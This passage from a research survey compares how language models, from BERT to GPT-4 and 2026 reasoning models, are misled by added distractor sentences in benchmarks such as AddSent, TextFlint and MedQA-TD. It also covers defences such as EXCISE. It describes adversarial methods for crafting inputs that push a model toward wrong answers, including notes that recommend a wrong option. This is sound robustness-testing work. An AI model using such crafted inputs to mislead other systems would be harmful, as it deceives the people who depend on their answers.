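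The rules also fit AddSent unusually well because the program checks for the changes AddSent makes to names, numbers and words with WordNet antonyms. It would have much less to detect in a distractor that kept the question's names, such as GPT-3.5's sentence about parliamentary committees and elephants.

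## Pretrained and large language models on the same distractors

Switching to a better pretrained model raised scores more than any defence that avoids training on distractors, except Zhou and colleagues' rules. In 2023 tests by Wu and colleagues, BERT-base scored 65.7 F1 on AddSent after ordinary training, and DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model, scored 86.5.

### How much of the gap pretraining closed

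Both scores are probably averages that include the unaltered passages. On the altered passages alone, BERT-base scored about 57 and DeBERTa-large about 83, assuming DeBERTa-large scored 94 on the unaltered ones.

These estimates allow a rough comparison with the models and people of 2017, all reading passages with one human-checked distractor:

| Reader | F1 without a distractor | F1 with a distractor | Drop |
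|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models of 2017, average | 75 | 39 | 36 |
| BERT-base | 87 | 57 | 30 |
| DeBERTa-large | 94 | 83 | 11 |
| People | 93 | 88 | 4 |

(The drops come from unrounded figures.)

BERT-base did better than the older models mainly because it was better at SQuAD in general. It scored 12 points higher than they did on unaltered passages, but still lost 30 points when a distractor was added. DeBERTa-large lost only 11 points, and on altered passages it closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the 2017 models and people. It was fine-tuned only on ordinary SQuAD, so its greater resistance must have come from its pretraining, size or design.

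### TextFlint's automatic test

A different test gave much less favourable results. In *TextFlint*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced a toolkit of the same name that alters test data for twelve language tasks. One of its alterations for reading comprehension, AddSentDiverse, adds a distractor to the passage without human editing. They applied AddSentDiverse to SQuAD's development set and tested six older networks and four pretrained models.

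The pretrained models averaged 88.7 F1 on the original passages, 9.5 points more than the older networks. With a distractor added, they averaged 35.0, only 4.1 points more than the older networks. DrQA, a network from 2017, scored 40.56 with a distractor, 8 points more than BERT.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, extended the comparison to newer models, including text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. In a companion study, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, added gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had optimised for chat. These are some of the F1 scores from the three studies on the same 9,292 questions, except that text-davinci-001 answered a sample of 1,000:

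| Model | Original | With a TextFlint distractor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.45 | 26.07 | 51.4 |
| DrQA | 79.62 | 40.56 | 39.1 |
| BERT | 87.09 | 32.47 | 54.6 |
| DeBERTa | 93.69 | 46.44 | 47.3 |
| LUKE | 95.15 | 57.46 | 37.7 |
| text-davinci-001, one example | 85.01 | 67.67 | 17.3 |
| text-davinci-003, one example | 88.20 | 70.75 | 17.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, one example | 80.31 | 58.36 | 22.0 |

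The first five models were trained on SQuAD. The GPT models were instead given a written instruction and one solved question, and each of their scores is an average over three different instructions.

Without a solved question, gpt-3.5-turbo had an F1 of only 55.26 on the original passages and 37.33 on the altered ones. Ye and colleagues explain that it tends to reply in full sentences, which often contain the correct answer but score badly. F1 penalizes the extra words. If the correct answer is "Prague" and a model replies "Tesla moved to Prague in 1880", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/6, so F1 is about 29. One solved question was enough to get the model to reply with a short phrase.

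Text-davinci-003's performance fell about as much as that of text-davinci-001, which belongs to the older GPT-3 series. Ye and colleagues concluded that robustness in reading comprehension had not changed significantly between GPT generations.

All three GPT models in the table lost much less than the models trained on SQuAD. This would be expected if training on SQuAD teaches models to choose the sentence that most resembles the question, since a single solved question can teach very little of that habit. But the GPT models were also far larger than BERT and had learned from far more text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on SQuAD. With three solved questions instead of one, text-davinci-003 gained 1.4 points on the original passages but lost 2.7 on the altered ones.

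### Why the two tests disagree

DeBERTa scored 86.5 on AddSent and 46.4 on TextFlint's test, and BERT's scores on the two tests are 33 points apart. Several differences between the tests could explain these gaps. TextFlint's published code helps narrow them down, although it may not be the exact version that produced the 2021 data.

Scoring accounts for a small part of the disagreement. TextFlint's code drops any question for which it can't produce a distractor, so every passage in the altered test has one, while 28% of the items in the AddSent file have none. Leaving those items out lowers BERT's score by about 8 points and DeBERTa's by about 3. Worst-case scoring cannot explain the rest, because TextFlint makes only one distractor per question and does so without querying the model.

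Both studies used the base version of BERT, so model size cannot explain its result, but size may explain some of DeBERTa's. Wu and colleagues tested the large version of DeBERTa. Chen and colleagues may have used a smaller one, since their DeBERTa scored below SpanBERT, an older model, on the original passages.

More varied fake answers are not the cause, despite the name AddSentDiverse. TextFlint's test shares that name with Wang and Bansal's method for making training data, but it doesn't vary the fake answers or put the distractors in random positions. It also often replaces names in the question with fixed substitutes. In its documentation, the distractor for "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" is "The UNICEF team of Kew Gardens represented the UNICEF at Champ Bowl 40." "UNICEF" appears twice because it is the toolkit's standard replacement for an organisation's initials.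 Varied fake answers would make little difference here in any case, because none of these models had trained on distractors.

That leaves the position of the sentence and the missing human check. Comparing the scores for passages with exactly one distractor shows how large the remaining disagreement is:

| Model | Human-checked (estimated F1) | TextFlint (F1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 38 | 26 | 12 |
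| BERT | 57 | 32 | 25 |
| DeBERTa | 83 | 46 | 37 |

The disagreement is larger for better models. This would make sense if some of TextFlint's distractors answer the question. A better model gets more of those questions right before the distractor is added, so it has more correct answers to lose, and reading better does not help when the passage contradicts itself.

TextFlint's code makes such distractors likely. Jia and Liang's program stopped if it could not change any word in the question, but TextFlint has no such check, and no human reviewer removes bad sentences afterwards. For example, "What causes precipitation to fall?" contains no name or number, and probably no word with a listed antonym. TextFlint would leave the question unchanged, insert a fake answer and produce something like "Hamster causes precipitation to fall", which contradicts the passage.

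Gui and colleagues asked three native speakers to rate 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each type of alteration, scoring how plausible and how grammatical the texts were from 1 to 5. Neither rating measures whether the original answer is still correct.

The share of questions that received a distractor gives a rough estimate of how many distractors are faulty. TextFlint produced a sentence for 9,292 of the 10,570 development questions, or 88%. In 2017, about 79% of the questions received a sentence that the crowdworkers approved. So around a tenth of TextFlint's test passages may contain a distractor that the original procedure would have rejected. If DeBERTa failed on all of these, its score would fall from 83 to about 74, still far above 46. The true share of faulty distractors could be higher, because the crowdworkers also repaired many faulty sentences that the program had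 produced.

Position may account for some of the rest, though the earlier evidence is against a large effect. Wang and Bansal found that a model that had not trained on distractors did about equally badly wherever they put one. When Gui and colleagues moved the answer sentence elsewhere in the passage, BERT's score barely changed (87.68 before and 87.25 after).

TextFlint always puts the distractor directly before the sentence with the answer, where it can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Jia and Liang avoided the middle of the passage for this reason. A model that resolves pronouns well might even lose more accuracy from this placement than a weak one.

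None of these studies ran the same trained model on the same sentences before and after human editing, or in both positions, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes. AddSent and AddOneSent better measure whether a model mistakes a distractor for an answer, because people checked that their sentences do not answer the question. TextFlint's test is more useful for comparing models, but it is also biased. A large language model may ignore the hamster because it learned in training that gravity makes rain fall, even though the passage no longer determines the answer.

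### Distractors without a passage

The best result for a large language model on Jia and Liang's own sentences comes from 57 examples in *Adversarial GLUE*. Wang and colleagues removed the passages from these examples and asked only whether the distractor answers the question. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of the trustworthiness of GPT models, reports that the examples misled GPT-3.5 10.52% of the time, which corresponds to 6 of the 57, and never misled GPT-4.

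| Model | Correct out of 57 |
|---|---|
| BERT-large | 6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 20 |
| DeBERTa-large | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 57 |

(The counts for the two GPT models assume that every example that failed to mislead them received a correct response.)

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are similar in size and design, and the main difference is that RoBERTa was pretrained more thoroughly. Its better result suggests that pretraining improves resistance to distractors, apart from any benefit of size.

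DeBERTa-large did little better than chance here, although it did well on passages with distractors. Like the RoBERTa model that Maharana and Bansal retrained, it seems to have been better at choosing the real evidence over a distractor than at rejecting a distractor when the real evidence was absent.

GPT-4 could evidently reject these sentences, but with only 57 examples, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The correct answer was also "no" every time, so a tendency to say "no" could have helped it. GPT-4 was not answering "no" to everything, since with the simplest prompt it got about 80% of the altered examples right on the full version of this task, where many of the correct answers are "yes".

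The instructions also differed considerably from those in the 2017 test. The basic prompt was to "identify whether the sentence answers the question", which directs the model to exactly the point that a distractor exploits. A longer version added a warning that an adversary might have altered the text, but this made almost no difference to GPT-4's average on *Adversarial GLUE* as a whole (78.41% with the warning, 78.18% without). A person who asks a question about a document gives no such instruction, so the model has to detect without being prompted that a sentence is about something else. The zero therefore cannot substitute for GPT-4's score on AddSent, where it would have to find the answer in a passage that also contains the distractor.

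### Whether the models had seen the answers

All these scores are from models from 2023 or earlier. The released files have become a less reliable test for newer models, because the questions, correct answers and distractors have been public since 2017. A model trained on internet text may have learned some of them, a problem known as contamination.

Companies seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to check which tasks a model was trained on. Ye and colleagues noticed that text-davinci-001 was weak at several language tasks but almost as good as its successors at reading comprehension. They suspected that OpenAI had included reading comprehension tasks in its training, but could not tell from the company's documentation.

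Wang and colleagues keep the test set of *Adversarial GLUE* private and require researchers to submit their models to a server, but this offers little protection for its 57 distractors. These distractors come from Jia and Liang's public files, so a model could have been trained on the sentences and their questions in a different format.

A model can also avoid a distractor without having seen any test file. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and a model trained on text about Tesla's life may have learned that he went to Prague. It can then answer correctly without comparing the two sentences in the passage, so the correct answer no longer shows whether the model interpreted the passage correctly.

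The 2023 results put some limit on how much memory can have helped. If text-davinci-003 had answered only from memory, an added sentence would not have lowered its score by 17 points, so it evidently relied on the passage for many questions. A score close to 100 on the released files would not support the same conclusion about a model, because it might have learned to reject distractors or might no longer need the passage. A low score would be easier to interpret, since neither knowledge nor memory of the correct answers would explain it.

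One check is to ask the questions without the passages and exclude those the model answers correctly. Changing the facts in the passage is more informative. Suppose the passage says Tesla left to study in Vienna instead of Prague, and a distractor says Tadakatsu moved to Chicago. A model that answers "Vienna" has used the right sentence, one that answers "Chicago" has been misled by the distractor, and one that answers "Prague" has relied on its training. Distractors for articles written after the model was trained would serve the same purpose, if people checked them as carefully as the crowdworkers did in 2017.

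## Kinds and positions of distracting text in current language models

Recent studies of language models mostly add different kinds of text from Jia and Liang's sentences, and their results depend on what the text contains and where it appears.

### Three kinds of distracting text

Added text can offer a competing answer to the question, make a similar statement about something else, or concern an unrelated subject. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, illustrate the differences with a question that a model can answer from memory, the completion of "The capital of Germany is". They report how text placed before the question changes the model's score for "Berlin":

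| Kind of text | Example | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Competing answer | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related entity | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Unrelated subject, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Unrelated subject, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
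| Random word | Calculator. | −0.2 |

The score is a logit, the raw number a model gives each possible next word before converting these numbers into probabilities. A rise of 1.8 makes "Berlin" about six times as likely relative to any word whose logit has not changed (e^1.8 ≈ 6). A fall of 2.3 makes it about a tenth as likely, so the longer sentence about computers does nearly as much harm as the false claim about Munich. These figures are for a single question and cover only the word "Berlin". The sentence about France may well raise the score for "Paris" too.

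AddSent's distractors are most like the sentence about France. For example, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" is worded like an answer to the question about Tesla but is about someone else. Jia and Liang's compatibility rule excludes sentences like the one about Munich. AddCommon's strings of common words are most like the random word.

### Why a related sentence can help or hurt

AddSent's distractors lowered the score of every model tested in 2017, although from the table alone one would expect them to help. This discrepancy probably arises because the answer comes from a different source in each of the two tasks.

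A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" learned the answer in training. An earlier sentence naming Paris as the capital of France works as a solved example, showing that the next word should be a city. "Paris" is unlikely to mislead the model, which has also learned that Paris is in France.

In a SQuAD question, the model has to find the answer in the passage. The answer's type, a city, does not help it choose between "Prague" and "Chicago", which the distractor added. Kukreja and colleagues found that the parts of a model that read answers from a text attend strongly to any candidate of the right type. For the question about Germany, a city such as Madrid drew attention even outside a sentence about capitals, while unrelated filler drew little. They did not test AddSent's sentences, but the same preference would direct a model towards "Chicago".

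A text that merely shares the question's topic may not help even with recall. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested an open model with 1.9 billion parameters and public training data. It found answers to 71% of the questions in SQuAD's development set in that data. The model answered 16.9% of those questions correctly from memory, and 15.4% after reading a passage on a related topic that lacked the answer. Unlike the sentence about Paris, such a passage does not show the form of the answer.

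Unrelated text lowers accuracy in a different way. Kukreja and colleagues studied five open models with at most 8 billion parameters and traced part of the effect to a small set of attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. These heads attend mostly to the question, but when the sentence about computers is added, they shift some of their attention to it and pass on less support for "Berlin". The added words do not directly suppress the correct answer. When they blocked about ten such heads per model from attending to the added text, four models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost to distractors, on average across four tasks.

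### MedQA-TD

The closest recent counterpart to AddSent is *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, October 2026), which added one irrelevant sentence to each of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For one question whose correct answer is "smudge cells", the added sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model choose "teardrop cells".

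The test is called MedQA-TD, for "targeted distractors", because each sentence is meant to suggest a particular wrong option. Some of the sentences attribute a medical detail to someone other than the patient, and others use a medical term in a joke or metaphor. Unlike AddSent's sentences, they do not imitate the question.

The sentences came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in three steps:

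1. The model wrote eight candidates for each wrong option.
2. It then judged which options each candidate pointed to, and Hong and colleagues dropped those that pointed to the correct one or missed their target.
3. It answered the question with each remaining candidate added, and Hong and colleagues kept the candidate that made it most prefer a wrong option over the correct one.

Like AddSent, this procedure uses a model's answers to choose the most harmful wording. But that model was not one of those tested, and all the tested models received the same sentences, as in AddOneSent.

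Two doctoral students in epidemiology independently read 100 randomly chosen questions, and neither thought that any added sentence changed the correct answer. With a sample of that size, the true share of questions whose answer changed could still be as high as 3 or 4%, which is small compared with the 19 to 32 points the models lost.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the two types of sentence. Hong and colleagues built the test with the distractor at the end of the case description, just before the question, and then moved it to the beginning and the middle.

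| Model | No distractor | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.0 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 51.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 57.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical, reasoning first) | 74.6 | 64.2 | 61.9 | 55.1 |
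| Falcon3-10B | 58.4 | 38.2 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9 | 56.9 | 57.1 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3 | 57.7 | 59.0 | 51.9 |

(Hong and colleagues count these as nine models, although Qwen3-8B appears twice.)

The distractors reduced Granite's accuracy to little more than the 25% expected from guessing. Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy loss from 29.7 to 20.5 points. Medical training gave no clear protection. With a distractor, the models chose the wrong answer it suggested 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without one.

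Distractors changed a model's answer more often when the model had been less sure of it. Hong and colleagues took the questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and sorted them by how strongly the model had favored the right option over the one the distractor targeted. In the quarter with the narrowest margins, the distractor changed 57 to 78% of answers to the target, compared with 10 to 25% in the quarter with the widest margins. A model that knew more medicine might therefore lose less accuracy, but the largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, and these results cannot show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

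### The effect of position

All nine models did worst when the distractor was at the end, losing about 23 points on average, compared with 15 or 16 in other positions. But position had hardly mattered for Wang and Bansal's SQuAD model before retraining.

The way Hong and colleagues chose the sentences may exaggerate the difference. GPT-OSS-120B presumably read each candidate at the end of the case, where it appears in the finished test, so the sentences they kept are those that worked best in that position.

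Gu and colleagues also found that distracting text reduced accuracy more when it was closer to the question, although they did not choose distractors by the harm they did. Their model answered 55.1% of the SQuAD questions correctly when it read only a passage with the answer. Accuracy fell to 45.7% with four related passages before the answer passage, and to 36.7% with four between the answer passage and the question.

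The last position is not always the most harmful, however. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it otherwise almost always got right, along with a note recommending a wrong option. This is text of the competing-answer kind. The table shows how often the model then answered incorrectly:

| Note | Before the question | After the options |
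|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong option only | 14% | 22% |
| Also gives a false argument for it | 67% | 40% |

The bare note did more harm at the end, while the note with an argument did more harm at the beginning. An independently worded version of the experiment gave the same pattern. The most harmful position for a distractor therefore depends on its content, so a test that uses only one position can underestimate the harm.

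Such a note also affects some models far more than others. Ni cites a 2026 study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model from Google. The MedQA-TD losses may therefore not apply to leading models.

### Blocking attention to the distractor

In a language model, attention weights determine how much information each word takes from the words before it. Hong and colleagues set the weights for the distractor's words to zero in every part of the model. The sentence stayed in the input, but later words could take no information from it.

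This restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Averaged over four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on MedQA-TD rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, compared with 64.8% on the original questions. The models could still work out the answer from the rest of the case, so they had lost accuracy because they used the added sentence.

Hong and colleagues also tried switching off a fixed set of attention heads that earlier studies had linked to distraction. This raised accuracy to 58.8%, but it did so by making the models avoid whatever option the added sentence suggested. When the sentence pointed to the correct option, the same change cut accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. Blocking the sentence itself gave 65.0% in that case, about the same as leaving it out. Kukreja and colleagues' method targets different heads and kept most of the benefit of helpful text in their tests, but they did not try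 it on sentences written to favour a particular wrong option.

Blocking a distractor requires knowing which sentence it is. Hong and colleagues' method for finding it, EXCISE, combines two measurements. The first is influence. Suppose that the model's two highest-scoring options are o₁ and o₂, with logits ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. EXCISE blocks each sentence of the case in turn and records how far the leading option's advantage shrinks:

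influence of sentence i = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ with sentence i blocked)

If "teardrop cells" leads "smudge cells" by 2, and blocking the parrot sentence puts "teardrop cells" 1 behind, that sentence has an influence of 2 − (−1) = 3. If blocking another sentence only reduces the lead to 1.5, that sentence has an influence of 0.5. EXCISE selects the sentence with the most influence.

In an ordinary case, that sentence may be the key symptom, and blocking it would be a mistake. EXCISE therefore also measures how well the sentence fits the rest of the case. It runs the model on the sentence alone and on the remaining sentences alone, averages the model's internal vectors in each run, and computes their cosine similarity c. It then compares this with the similarities of the other sentences:

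discordance = −(c − mean of the others) / standard deviation of the others

If the parrot sentence has a similarity of 0.1 and the others average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its discordance is 2. EXCISE blocks the selected sentence only if its discordance exceeds a threshold, which was 1 in the parrot example.

The second measurement works because the model's internal vectors distinguish the distractor from the other sentences even when it misleads the model. On questions where the distractor turned a right answer into a wrong one, it was the most discordant sentence 78 to 93% of the time. On unaltered questions, the most influential sentence was the most discordant 12 to 13% of the time, slightly less than chance.

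| Model | No distractor | With distractor | With distractor and EXCISE | No distractor, with EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 40.7 | 57.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 33.7 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B (medical) | 63.0 | 37.7 | 59.2 | 61.5 |

EXCISE achieved about four-fifths of the gain that came from blocking a known distractor. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information changed their accuracy on MedQA-TD by at most half a point. In the parrot example, Llama wrote in its reasoning that the parrot was a red herring but still used it as a clue.

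Hong and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which always blocks the last sentence of the case. With the distractor at the end, it did slightly better than EXCISE. With the distractor anywhere else, it lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Jia and Liang suspected that their retrained BiDAF used the same shortcut of ignoring the last sentence, which also failed when the distractor was moved. EXCISE's accuracy changed by no more than 3.2 points between positions.

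It is unclear whether EXCISE would work as well on AddSent. The method needs a list of answer options to compare, which SQuAD does not provide, and a distractor that does not fit the rest of the text. A sentence about a parrot stands out in a medical case, but one about another quarterback in another championship game fits easily into a paragraph about the Super Bowl. Even on MedQA-TD, the fit test was weakest for sentences about other people's medical details, possibly because a relative's illness is closer to the case than a joke is. EXCISE also runs the model about 25 times per question and needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders could not use it on a model available only through a company's servers.

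### Plausible text and reasoning models

*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) suggested that plausible text misleads large language models more than shared wording does. The researchers used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They first tried an older attack that adds paragraphs worded like the question. It had worked well on models trained on HotpotQA, but it did not lower the scores of Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B or Mixtral-8x7B.

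Bhuiya and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of false paragraphs that lead step by step to a wrong answer. One question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The first false paragraph puts the team's playoff games in an invented Maple Leaf Arena, and the second gives that arena 4,500 seats. With two false paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9. On other questions, with four false paragraphs, it fell from 91.1 to 77.0. GPT-3.5's F1 fell 24 points overall.

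These paragraphs are less certain to be valid than AddSent's sentences. Teams play some playoff games at home, so a reader could reasonably answer with the Maple Leaf Arena. Bhuiya and colleagues found no contradictions in 100 examples with altered names, and removed 13 of 132 examples with other changes. Five people who read only the relevant lines of 49 examples answered 70.6% correctly on average, or 84.6% when their answers were combined by vote. There is no score for the same questions without the false paragraphs, so it is hard to tell how much the distractors confused these readers.

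Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are not immune either. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven of them on eleven datasets, adding a random document, a random chat conversation, or text that a language model had written to resemble the task. These are the scores on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers the model must piece together from several documents:

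| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Question-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |

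Question-like text did the most harm to every model tested. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best score without distractors, and unrelated text barely lowered it, but question-like text lowered it by 50 points, far more than for DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. On competition mathematics, where the answer is not in any document, question-like text lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by only 4.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 lost almost 35 points on the same problems, so not every model resists question-like text when it has to work out an answer instead of finding one.

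Lee and colleagues report that distractors cut average performance by up to 80%, but they used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The 80% drop is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one dataset fell to 0.8. With an ordinary average over the eleven datasets, its drop is about 45%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's is 29% instead of 38%. Their filter removed distractors that might help with the task, which is not the same as checking that the original answer is still correct. Gemini-2.5-Pro, released in 2025, is the strongest model they tested, and Google has since released several more capable ones.

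Lee and colleagues found that distractors more similar to the question went with lower accuracy and longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra steps were probably about whether the similar text was relevant. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) reports that familiar-looking text also distracted a small classification model more. The model's accuracy fell from 79% to 57% with 800 tokens (words or parts of words) of encyclopedia text, but to 42% when the added text looked like its usual input.

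### Distractors in long inputs

Current models can read hundreds of pages at once, so a single question may come with many distracting passages. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-Next-80B on four question-answering datasets. They varied the share of distracting passages while keeping the input at about 128,000 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the rest of the input mixed related Wikipedia passages that lacked the answer with either repeated filler sentences or random passages.

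The first related passages did most of the harm. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, the first 10% of them caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if every passage did equal damage. The first 10% is still about a hundred passages, so the result does not show that a single distractor is enough to mislead a model in a long input.

Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by the way passages compete for attention. If a share p of the distracting text is related to the question, the attention left for the answer passage is

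A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the total pull of the distracting text if all of it were filler, b is its pull if all of it were related passages, and c is the pull of the question and instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured value of b is about 340 times a. If 10% of the distracting text is related, the related passages have a pull of 0.1 × 340 = 34 in units of a, compared with 0.9 for the filler, or about 97% of the distractors' total pull. Adding more related passages then changes little, because they already receive most of the attention that goes to distractors.

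The same reasoning suggests that removing only some of the related passages should not help much. Gao and colleagues started with inputs whose distracting text was 80% related and 20% random, and gradually removed related passages. In a second test, they reversed the proportions and removed random passages. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both tests until the input was down to about 47,000 tokens, so the improvement came mainly from shortening the input. Removing related passages had a clear advantage only at the end, when those passages made up 3% of the distracting text.
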